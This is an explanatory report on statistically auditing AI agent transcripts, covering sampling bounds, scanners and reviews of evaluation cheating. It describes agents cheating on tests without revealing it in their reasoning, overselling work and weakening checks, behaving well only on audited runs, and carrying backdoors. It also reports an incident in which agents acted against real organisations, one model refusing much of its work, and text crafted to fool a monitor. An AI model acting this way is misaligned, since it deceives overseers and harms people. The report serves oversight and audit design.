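A change in the error rate takes longer to detect when errors are rare, because most transcripts contain no error either before or after the change. Suppose an agent's error rate rises from 0.5 to 2 percent and people check a random tenth of its work. Even a test that bets on exactly those two rates needs more than 230 checks on average to reach a wealth of 20, by which time the agent has delivered over 2,300 transcripts. If the test had already run for 300 checks at the old rate, its wealth would typically have fallen to about 0.09, and the average delay would exceed 420 checks. Starting a new bet with each batch limits the delay, but then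 the 5 percent risk of a false alarm applies to each batch separately.

### Watching several streams at once

A company might run the same agent for ten customers and want an alarm if any of them starts to receive bad work. The usual method keeps a separate bet for each of the k streams and applies the Bonferroni correction, raising the alarm when the wealth of any bet reaches k/α. With ten streams and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 200 instead of 20, and wealth that grows at a constant percentage rate takes 77 percent longer to reach it.

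Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare the Bonferroni method with other ways to combine the evidence, all of which keep the threshold at 1/α. Averaging the wealths never takes longer, because the average is at least as large as the highest wealth divided by k. Multiplying the wealths is faster when many streams are bad, but when only a few are, their gains cannot offset the losses from many good streams. Multiplication also requires the streams to be independent, and a shared outage would make them dependent. Their balanced test puts half the starting wealth on the average and half on the product.

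In 1,000 simulations of 250 streams, the permitted risk was 1 percent. When about 1 percent of the streams were bad, the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test did about as well as the average. When 30 percent were bad, all the methods took roughly 140 to 200 steps. When 75 percent were bad, the product and the balanced test took no more than about 50 steps, and the others took longer.

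The balanced test was also nearly as fast as the fastest method on real predictions from a medical imaging model, both when predictions were biased for most of the ten groups of images and after the researchers had corrected all but one. It is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows how widespread a problem will be.

These tests start from the hypothesis that every stream is sound. An alarm is evidence against that hypothesis, but the lack of an alarm does not show that it is true. To approve all ten customers' work, the auditor still needs enough clean checks from each stream.

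### Weighting by potential harm

A misspelt comment and a deleted database each count as one error toward a 1 percent bound. If the agent deleted a database in only one transcript in the batch, a random sample of 277 transcripts has an 86 percent chance of missing it.

Accountants have a similar problem, since a mistake in a large payment matters more than one in a small payment. They therefore often select items in proportion to their value. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) combine this with betting to create a risk-limiting financial audit. If π is a transaction's share of the total value and f is the fraction of it that is misstated, the audit estimates

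misstated share of the total = Σ π × f.

The auditor draws transactions one at a time, each with probability proportional to its value, and determines the correct amounts. The audit stops when a confidence sequence for the misstated share is narrow enough.

In simulations, sampling by value needed fewer checks than uniform sampling, and the advantage was greatest when a few transactions held most of the value. AI predictions of which transactions are misstated can reduce the number of checks further. An auditor who knows that the predictions are accurate to within a certain margin can use them to help set each transaction's chance of selection. Otherwise the method uses them only to adjust the estimate, and gradually stops using them if they turn out to be useless.

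Suppose the agent had permission to alter the customer database in 100 of the 2,000 transcripts. The auditor gives each of these a weight of 100 for its potential harm and each of the others a weight of 1, for a total of 11,900. In the simplest version, the auditor draws transcripts with probability proportional to weight and puts each one back before the next draw. If faulty transcripts hold at least 1 percent of the weight, every draw has at least a 1 percent chance of finding one. After 299 draws with no faults, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that faulty transcripts hold less than 1 percent of the weight. Because many draws repeat a transcript, the auditor reads only 139 different ones on average, including 92 of the 100 with database permission, which takes about 46 hours.

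Certainty would require far more readings. Shekhar and colleagues note that the best strategy for 100 percent confidence is to check the largest items first until the unchecked items hold less than the tolerated share, which would take about 1,880 readings here.

The weighted bound still allows one faulty database run and 18 minor errors to remain, because one percent of the total weight is 119. If even one faulty database run is unacceptable, sampling helps little, because ruling out a single error in a class with 95 percent confidence requires reading 95 percent of the class and finding no errors. The only sound choice is to read the whole class. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors of accounts should likewise examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, such as one where a single misstatement could exceed the tolerable total.

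If the auditor reads all 100 database runs and then finds no errors in a random sample of 263 from the other 1,900, the audit takes 363 readings, or 121 hours. That is 29 hours more than the plain audit. Since reviewers miss errors, the auditor should have two people each read the most serious class separately.

The weights have to reflect what the agent could have done. The recorded amount of a payment caps what the company can lose on it, but a task description doesn't cap the harm an agent can do. An agent asked to tidy some documentation could delete a database if it had access, so permissions and logged tool calls are a better basis for weights than the task's stated purpose. Harm that builds up across several transcripts, each harmless alone, needs a unit of review other than the single transcript (see "Applying the rules to agent transcripts").

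### A sample the agent cannot predict

The guarantee also requires that neither the system under audit nor an employee who wants the batch to pass can predict or influence which runs are checked. If a company always checked the first 277 runs of each month, an agent that learned this could work carefully on those runs and carelessly on the rest.

Drawing the sample after the work is finished solves this problem for completed outputs, because the agent's actions cannot affect a fair draw. The calculation holds even if the agent tried to deceive the auditor about which transcripts were faulty, provided reviewers recognise the errors they read.

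As in the election audits, the company has to fix the list before anyone generates the random seed. It should also store copies of the transcripts where the agent cannot change them. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would reveal any later alteration. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains that observers can reproduce the selection from the seed, the list of ballots and a published generator.

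For a continuous stream, the auditor should decide whether to check each output only after the agent has finished it. If a plan alternates between full and partial checking, an agent that could tell when checking had dropped to one output in ten might take less care from then on. When scanner scores guide the sampling, the agent also has some influence over what gets checked, since a transcript written to look harmless is less likely to be selected. The weighted estimate stays valid, but the sample will contain fewer errors.

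Even a fairly drawn sample cannot include work that is missing from the list. The PCAOB standard therefore suggests sampling from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when the concern is unrecorded sales. For an agent, the auditor could start from billing records or server logs and check that every run has a transcript.

The draw also does not show how the agent behaves outside the batch. If the agent works carefully whenever it recognises that its transcripts will be kept for audit, the batch may be clean and the bound correct while its unrecorded runs are much worse. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the batch would leave no trace in the transcripts. To cover the agent's ordinary work, the company has to record every run the agent makes and make each one eligible for selection, so that the agent has no runs exempt from audit in which to behave differently.

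## Applying the rules to agent transcripts

The sampling rules assume that a reviewer can read an output, judge it separately from other outputs and recognise its errors. Agent transcripts often break these assumptions because they are long, depend on one another and omit some of what happened.

### Transcripts too long to check

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Most had 100 to 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. Reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes, twice the time allowed for each of the 2,000 coding transcripts. The largest evaluation runs use 100 million tokens or more per task. Much of that may be the same text processed again at each step, but even if only 1 percent were new, reading the new text would take about 50 hours.

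Reviewers will skim transcripts this long, so their sensitivity probably falls as length increases. They may also replace a very long transcript with a shorter one, and then the sample is no longer random. If they skip the longest tenth of the batch, they learn nothing about the error rate in those 200 transcripts. The auditor should count a sampled transcript as faulty if nobody finishes reading it.

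Long transcripts are a problem for scanners too. AISI first gave its scanner whole transcripts, but got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. Each message scanned is another chance for a false alarm, however. *ASSERT* gives the formula for a transcript checked against k criteria. If each check independently raises a false alarm with probability α, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. The same formula applies when k is the number of messages. A scanner that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 would flag 10 percent of sound transcripts with 100 messages and 33 percent of those with 400.

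### Step, transcript or task

If a transcript counts as one output, a single faulty step makes the whole transcript wrong. Sampling individual steps may not reduce the reading needed to limit the number of wrong transcripts. Suppose each of the 2,000 transcripts has 100 steps. An auditor who reads 299 random steps and finds no errors can conclude that fewer than 1 percent of the 200,000 steps are faulty, but that still allows almost 2,000 faulty steps, enough for one in nearly every transcript. To rule out 20 transcripts with one faulty step each, the auditor would have to read about 27,800 random steps, about as many as the 27,700 in the 277 whole transcripts that would support the same conclusion.

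A reviewer also can't judge many steps in isolation. A command that deletes a folder may be correct or disastrous, depending on what the user requested 60 steps earlier.

Sometimes even a transcript is too small a unit. A company might run the agent ten times on each task and keep the best result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, counts the whole search, including the final selection, as one unit. Its audits test how often an agent reproduces a given result, and 90 runs without a success show at 99 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. But an agent that succeeds in 5 percent of single runs has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

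Selection can also concentrate errors. Suppose 2 percent of runs cheat on the automatic tests and always pass, while honest runs at a hard task pass 5 percent of the time. If the company keeps only passing runs, 29 percent of the runs it keeps are cheats, but a random sample of all runs would put the error rate at about 2 percent.

The unit should therefore be whatever the company accepts or rejects as a whole. For the 2,000 transcripts, the unit is a single run, because the company uses the work from every run. If the company kept only one result per task, the auditor would sample tasks and would have to examine how the company chose among the attempts.

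### Problems that leave no trace

Reviewers' sensitivity is zero for errors that the transcript doesn't show. Mohl and colleagues created such cases while developing their scanners for benchmark flaws. They gave agents access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely showed clearly that an agent had used it. Agents often worked through the task honestly, and some failed using their own solutions.

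The agent's reasoning may not reveal cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which itself varies how much it reasons, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

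An auditor should define errors by what the agent did and also look for evidence outside the transcript. In July 2026, some agents in a UK AI Security Institute test began to act against real people and organisations. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff then found the explanation in the transcripts.

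### Violations spread across many transcripts

Some violations are visible only when a reviewer compares several transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, gives the example of two user requests, one for a script that encrypts files and one for a web page that demands payment to unlock them. Each request might pass as ordinary work, but together they make ransomware.

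The assumption that each output is right or wrong by itself fails when a violation is spread over several transcripts, and a random sample is almost useless for finding such a violation. If it is spread over six of the 2,000 transcripts, a random sample of 277 has about a seven-in-a-million chance of containing all six. Even reading all 2,000 might not reveal the violation if different people read the six.

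Stein and colleagues built a system called Meerkat for such cases. It groups similar transcripts, and an AI agent then searches the groups for sets of transcripts that together break a rule written in plain language. They tested it on collections in which six of about 600 transcripts formed a misuse campaign. On biology campaigns, Meerkat had an average precision of 0.14, where 1 means a perfect ranking, compared with near zero for a monitor that scored each transcript separately.

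That is better, but far too weak to certify a batch. On one hard cybersecurity case, Meerkat ranked the transcripts better than chance in 10 percent of runs at its lowest reasoning effort and 50 percent at its highest. An attacker who knew how the grouping worked could cut average precision on similar cases from 0.10 to 0.01 by adding text to the transcripts.

The AISI incident also spanned several transcripts. The institute ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Most of these actions were part of a sustained effort by a single agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent left messages, accounts and files online, which later agents found and used. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, so 10 is a direct count for that batch, though the reviewers may have missed some. The 8 percent rate is much less certain as a forecast for new runs, because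 the ten runs were not independent.

For violations of this kind, the batch is a single unit, and a sample of one gives no useful bound on a rate. An auditor should search the whole batch for linked transcripts and report the result separately from the error rate.

### A study of scanners and human graders

The July 2026 study by Mohl and colleagues is the most detailed test so far of statistical sampling on agent transcripts. They looked for four kinds of flaw in agentic benchmarks, which are tests where an AI agent works through tasks with tools:

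- Ground truth access means that the agent could see the answer or other information it should not have had.
- Tool failure means that a broken program, website or setting could make the agent fail.
- Guessing vulnerability means that the agent could pass by guessing.
- Answer format ambiguity means that the instructions left out a requirement, so that a correct answer could be marked wrong.

In one task, the agent had to run three programs and report the label of a line on the resulting plot. The label was written in the plotting program, so the agent read it there and never ran the programs.

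Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a violation. The paper reports 770 graded transcripts for developing the scanners and 742 for testing them. Each total is the sum of the gradings for the four flaws, so a transcript graded for two flaws seems to count twice.

They planned the samples with a tolerance of 5 percent. If the review finds no violations, about 75 transcripts are enough for people who catch 80 percent of violations, and about 120 for a scanner that catches 50 percent. The formula for reviewers who miss errors gives 74 and 119 transcripts. Estimating the violation rate to within five percentage points takes about 200 transcripts if the rate is below 10 percent.

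Measuring a scanner's sensitivity is much harder, because only confirmed violations count toward the sample. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 of them, which would take 1,000 random transcripts if 10 percent had the flaw and 10,000 if 1 percent did. At the 1 percent rate, the whole batch of 2,000 would contain only 20. Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validating a scanner as an open question in the field.

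The table shows the test results. The last column counts a transcript as flagged if either scanner flagged it.

| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4: sensitivity, specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity, specificity | Either: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 62 | 70%, 84% | 42%, 95% | 75%, 80% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 20 | 25%, 97% | 45%, 89% | 61%, 87% |
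| Guessing vulnerability | 19 | 93%, 86% | 44%, 94% | 93%, 83% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74%, 89% | 17%, 92% | 78%, 83% |

No flaw had close to 100 confirmed cases, so the estimates are rough. For tool failure, the 95 percent interval for the combined scanners' sensitivity runs from 45 to 100 percent.

Weighting lowers the estimate of GPT-5.4's sensitivity for answer format from 70 percent to 25 percent. The model flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, but the researchers had graded a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, which inflated the unweighted figure.

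Scanners can also fail on unfamiliar material. One benchmark not used to develop the scanners consisted of conversations between an agent and a customer. The GPT-5.4 scanner treated ordinary parts of these conversations, such as an order number, as leaked answers.

Mohl and colleagues have doubts about the human grades used as the standard. Long transcripts and complicated code are hard to grade, people may have missed violations, and graders reasonably disagreed about what counted as one. The graders of the test set also saw the scanners' output, which may have biased their verdicts toward it and made the scanners look better than they are. They also suggest that a well-tuned scanner might outperform people.

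Their sample sizes also assume independent transcripts. The paper says this assumption may make the intervals too cautious when a benchmark's tasks are highly correlated. But for conclusions about new tasks, clustering normally makes the intervals too narrow.

The random samples can be used to estimate how common each flaw was, but 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark are too few for a tight upper bound.

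### Reviews of thousands of transcripts

Larger reviews have mostly searched for problems instead of sampling. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff read some failed attempts at ten tasks, noted what looked wrong and then searched for the same signs by computer. A search for set phrases found that one model had refused to help in about 30 percent of its attempts, so its test scores were weak evidence of its ability on those tasks.

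Counting phrases in every transcript has no sampling error, but it misses refusals that use other words. AISI also ran AI scanners on a subset of the tasks and spot-checked the results. The review does not bound how common a problem is, and AISI acknowledges that a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that does.

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three AI reviewers gave each suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept those that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

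The centre found successful cheating in 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8 percent on its version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software weaknesses. The CVE-Bench cases were clustered because several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks.

Hamin and Edelman call the rates lower bounds. People had removed the false alarms, but nobody had measured how many cases the AI reviewers missed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch rare cheating. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a random sample of 100 logs would contain no cheating 74 percent of the time.

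A lower bound can be far below the true rate. Stein and colleagues used Meerkat on runs of the same hacking challenges and confirmed cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent. They report that this is about four times the rate in earlier audits. Their result is only roughly comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI examined different runs and counted all logs, not only successes.

Meerkat also found that the leading entry on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had supplied its agent with files containing the answers to some tasks. Replacing the results of runs that mentioned those files with the next-best entry's results lowered the leading entry's score from 81.8 to 71.7 percent and its rank from first to fourteenth.

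An August 2026 study covered 8,600 real coding sessions. The researchers looked for agents that oversold their work, for instance by reporting tests they had not run, or that weakened or avoided checks on that work. An AI judge applied written rubrics to each transcript, and a second model argued against every severe finding. The researchers refined the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read some of the severe cases themselves and compared the judge with a small set of human labels. They found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions and severe evasion of checks in 1.9 percent.

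These rates are neither upper nor lower bounds. People did not confirm every case, so some may be false alarms. Others may have been missed, since the researchers found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than active misconduct. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose detailed review rules gave the agent more rules to break.

Many of the sessions came from a public collection that *SWE-chat* describes. The collection's sessions come from open-source developers, who are not a random sample of people using coding agents. *Dataset Card for SWE-chat* lists 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, an average of 29 per repository. If sessions from the same repository had a correlation of only 0.1, the collection would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent sessions.

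Any of these reviews could have produced an upper bound if it had also included a random sample of the transcripts its search had not flagged.

### One audit from start to finish

The auditor of the 2,000 transcripts can combine a search for errors with a random sample that bounds how many errors the search missed. The tolerance is 1 percent, so the batch should pass only if fewer than 20 transcripts still contain an error after repairs.

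The auditor first writes down what counts as an error. Errors might include altering a test to make it pass, reporting a check that never ran, exposing a password, changing data outside the task and breaking a stated requirement. The definition covers only errors that a reader can recognise in a single transcript. The auditor then checks the list of transcripts against billing records and stores protected copies.

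Next, the auditor runs AI scanners on all 2,000 transcripts. AISI paid about £30 to run one scanner on 90 long transcripts, which suggests roughly £670 for 2,000. Suppose 40 transcripts are faulty, and the scanners flag 200, including 37 of the faulty ones. That would be only 163 false alarms, which is optimistic. At the specificities that Mohl and colleagues measured for their combined scanners, there would be 250 to 400 for each kind of flaw. The auditor also has an AI agent search for violations spread across transcripts, and compares the transcripts with network and server logs.

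Two people then separately read every flagged transcript, which takes 133 hours. If each independently catches 82 percent of errors, together they find about 36 of the 37. After the company repairs those, about 4 faulty transcripts remain, 1 that both readers missed and 3 that the scanners missed. A single reader would have missed about 7 of the 37, leaving about 10 in total.

The auditor now puts all 2,000 transcripts, including the repaired ones, in random order and gives them to reviewers who do not know which were flagged. Sampling only the unflagged group would take slightly less work, but it would miss errors that the first readers overlooked or the repairs introduced. Nobody may adjust the scanners or the groups in response to the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise require the selection method to be fixed before anyone sees the audit's results, because their guarantee fails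 otherwise.

To measure sensitivity, the auditor mixes in 50 transcripts with planted errors. The batch can pass only if reviewers catch at least 37 of them, which shows at 95 percent confidence that they catch more than 60 percent of such errors. Reviewers whose true catch rate is 82 percent will reach 37 about 95 percent of the time. Raising the 60 percent requirement to 70 percent would shorten the random sample, but reviewers would have to catch 41, which the same reviewers would do only 59 percent of the time.

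After each reading, the auditor updates an anytime-valid evidence score. The score measures how strongly the readings favor 2 remaining faulty transcripts over 20, assuming that reviewers catch 60 percent of the faulty transcripts they read. After 200 clean readings the score is about 3, and after 400 it is about 10. The batch passes when the score reaches 20 and the reviewers have caught enough planted errors.

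The auditor does not have to split the 5 percent risk between these two tests. If reviewers catch less than 60 percent of errors, they will probably fail the planted test. If they catch 60 percent or more, a bad batch has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching a score of 20. Either way, a bad batch passes at most 5 percent of the time. This works because the auditor chose 60 percent in advance. An auditor who instead estimates the catch rate from the planted results has to split the risk.

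The table shows when the batch can pass. The total includes the 400 readings of flagged transcripts and 50 planted errors, and each extension adds 50 new planted errors.

| Errors found in the random sample | Sample readings needed to pass | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 320 hours |
| One | 849 | 450 hours |
| Two | 1,224 | 591 hours |
| Three or more | cannot pass on the sample | – |

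With 4 faulty transcripts left, the batch passes about 70 percent of the time. With 10 left, as happens when the flagged group is read only once, it passes about 15 percent of the time. A weak scanner also lowers the pass rate. If it flagged 30 of the 40 faulty transcripts instead of 37, the batch would pass about 10 percent of the time.

After one or two errors, the auditor extends the sample if the company is willing to pay for it. After a third error, the company can reject the batch or have people read everything that remains. Even a full reading will miss some errors. If reviewers have read all 2,000 repaired transcripts, passed the planted test and found no more than 15 errors in total, the auditor can still conclude that fewer than 20 remain. If they found more, the company should have the whole batch read again or reject it. If they failed the planted test, the auditor cannot approve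 the batch until better reviewers have read it.

Suppose the 510 readings are clean and the reviewers catch 41 planted errors. The auditor can then state:

If reviewers are at least as likely to catch the remaining errors as the planted ones, we can say with 95 percent confidence that, after repairs, fewer than 20 of these 2,000 transcripts still contain an error on the written list.

The proviso matters most because the auditor could not tell from the random sample whether the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones. They should therefore publish the written list and a description of the planted errors with the claim.

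### The three traditions compared

This audit takes its error tolerance from acceptance sampling, its stopping rule from sequential testing, and its search method from technology-assisted review. Each method can also be used alone. The review effort listed in the table is for 95 percent confidence and assumes that reviewers miss no errors.

| Tradition | Guarantee | Cost for the 2,000 transcripts | Best fit |
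|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance sampling | A batch with 1 percent errors passes at most 5 percent of the time, if the auditor keeps to the planned sample | 277 clean readings (92 hours), or 431 with one error allowed (144 hours) | One finished delivery and a fixed budget |
| Sequential testing, anytime-valid form | The same limit on false passes, whenever the auditor stops | 306 clean readings (102 hours), or 376 on average with 2 faulty transcripts (125 hours) | Audits that may end early or need extending |
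| Technology-assisted review with a random sample | The review has found at least 95 percent of all errors | 1,447 readings (482 hours), if the first 500 contain 38 errors and the rest none | Tracing every case of a serious fault |

The worked audit takes at least 320 hours, more than three times as long as the shortest plan. Most of the extra time goes to reading the flagged transcripts twice, which a company can skip if it only wants a verdict and expects few errors. The random sample of 510 would still be necessary, because its size depends on how many errors the reviewers might miss.
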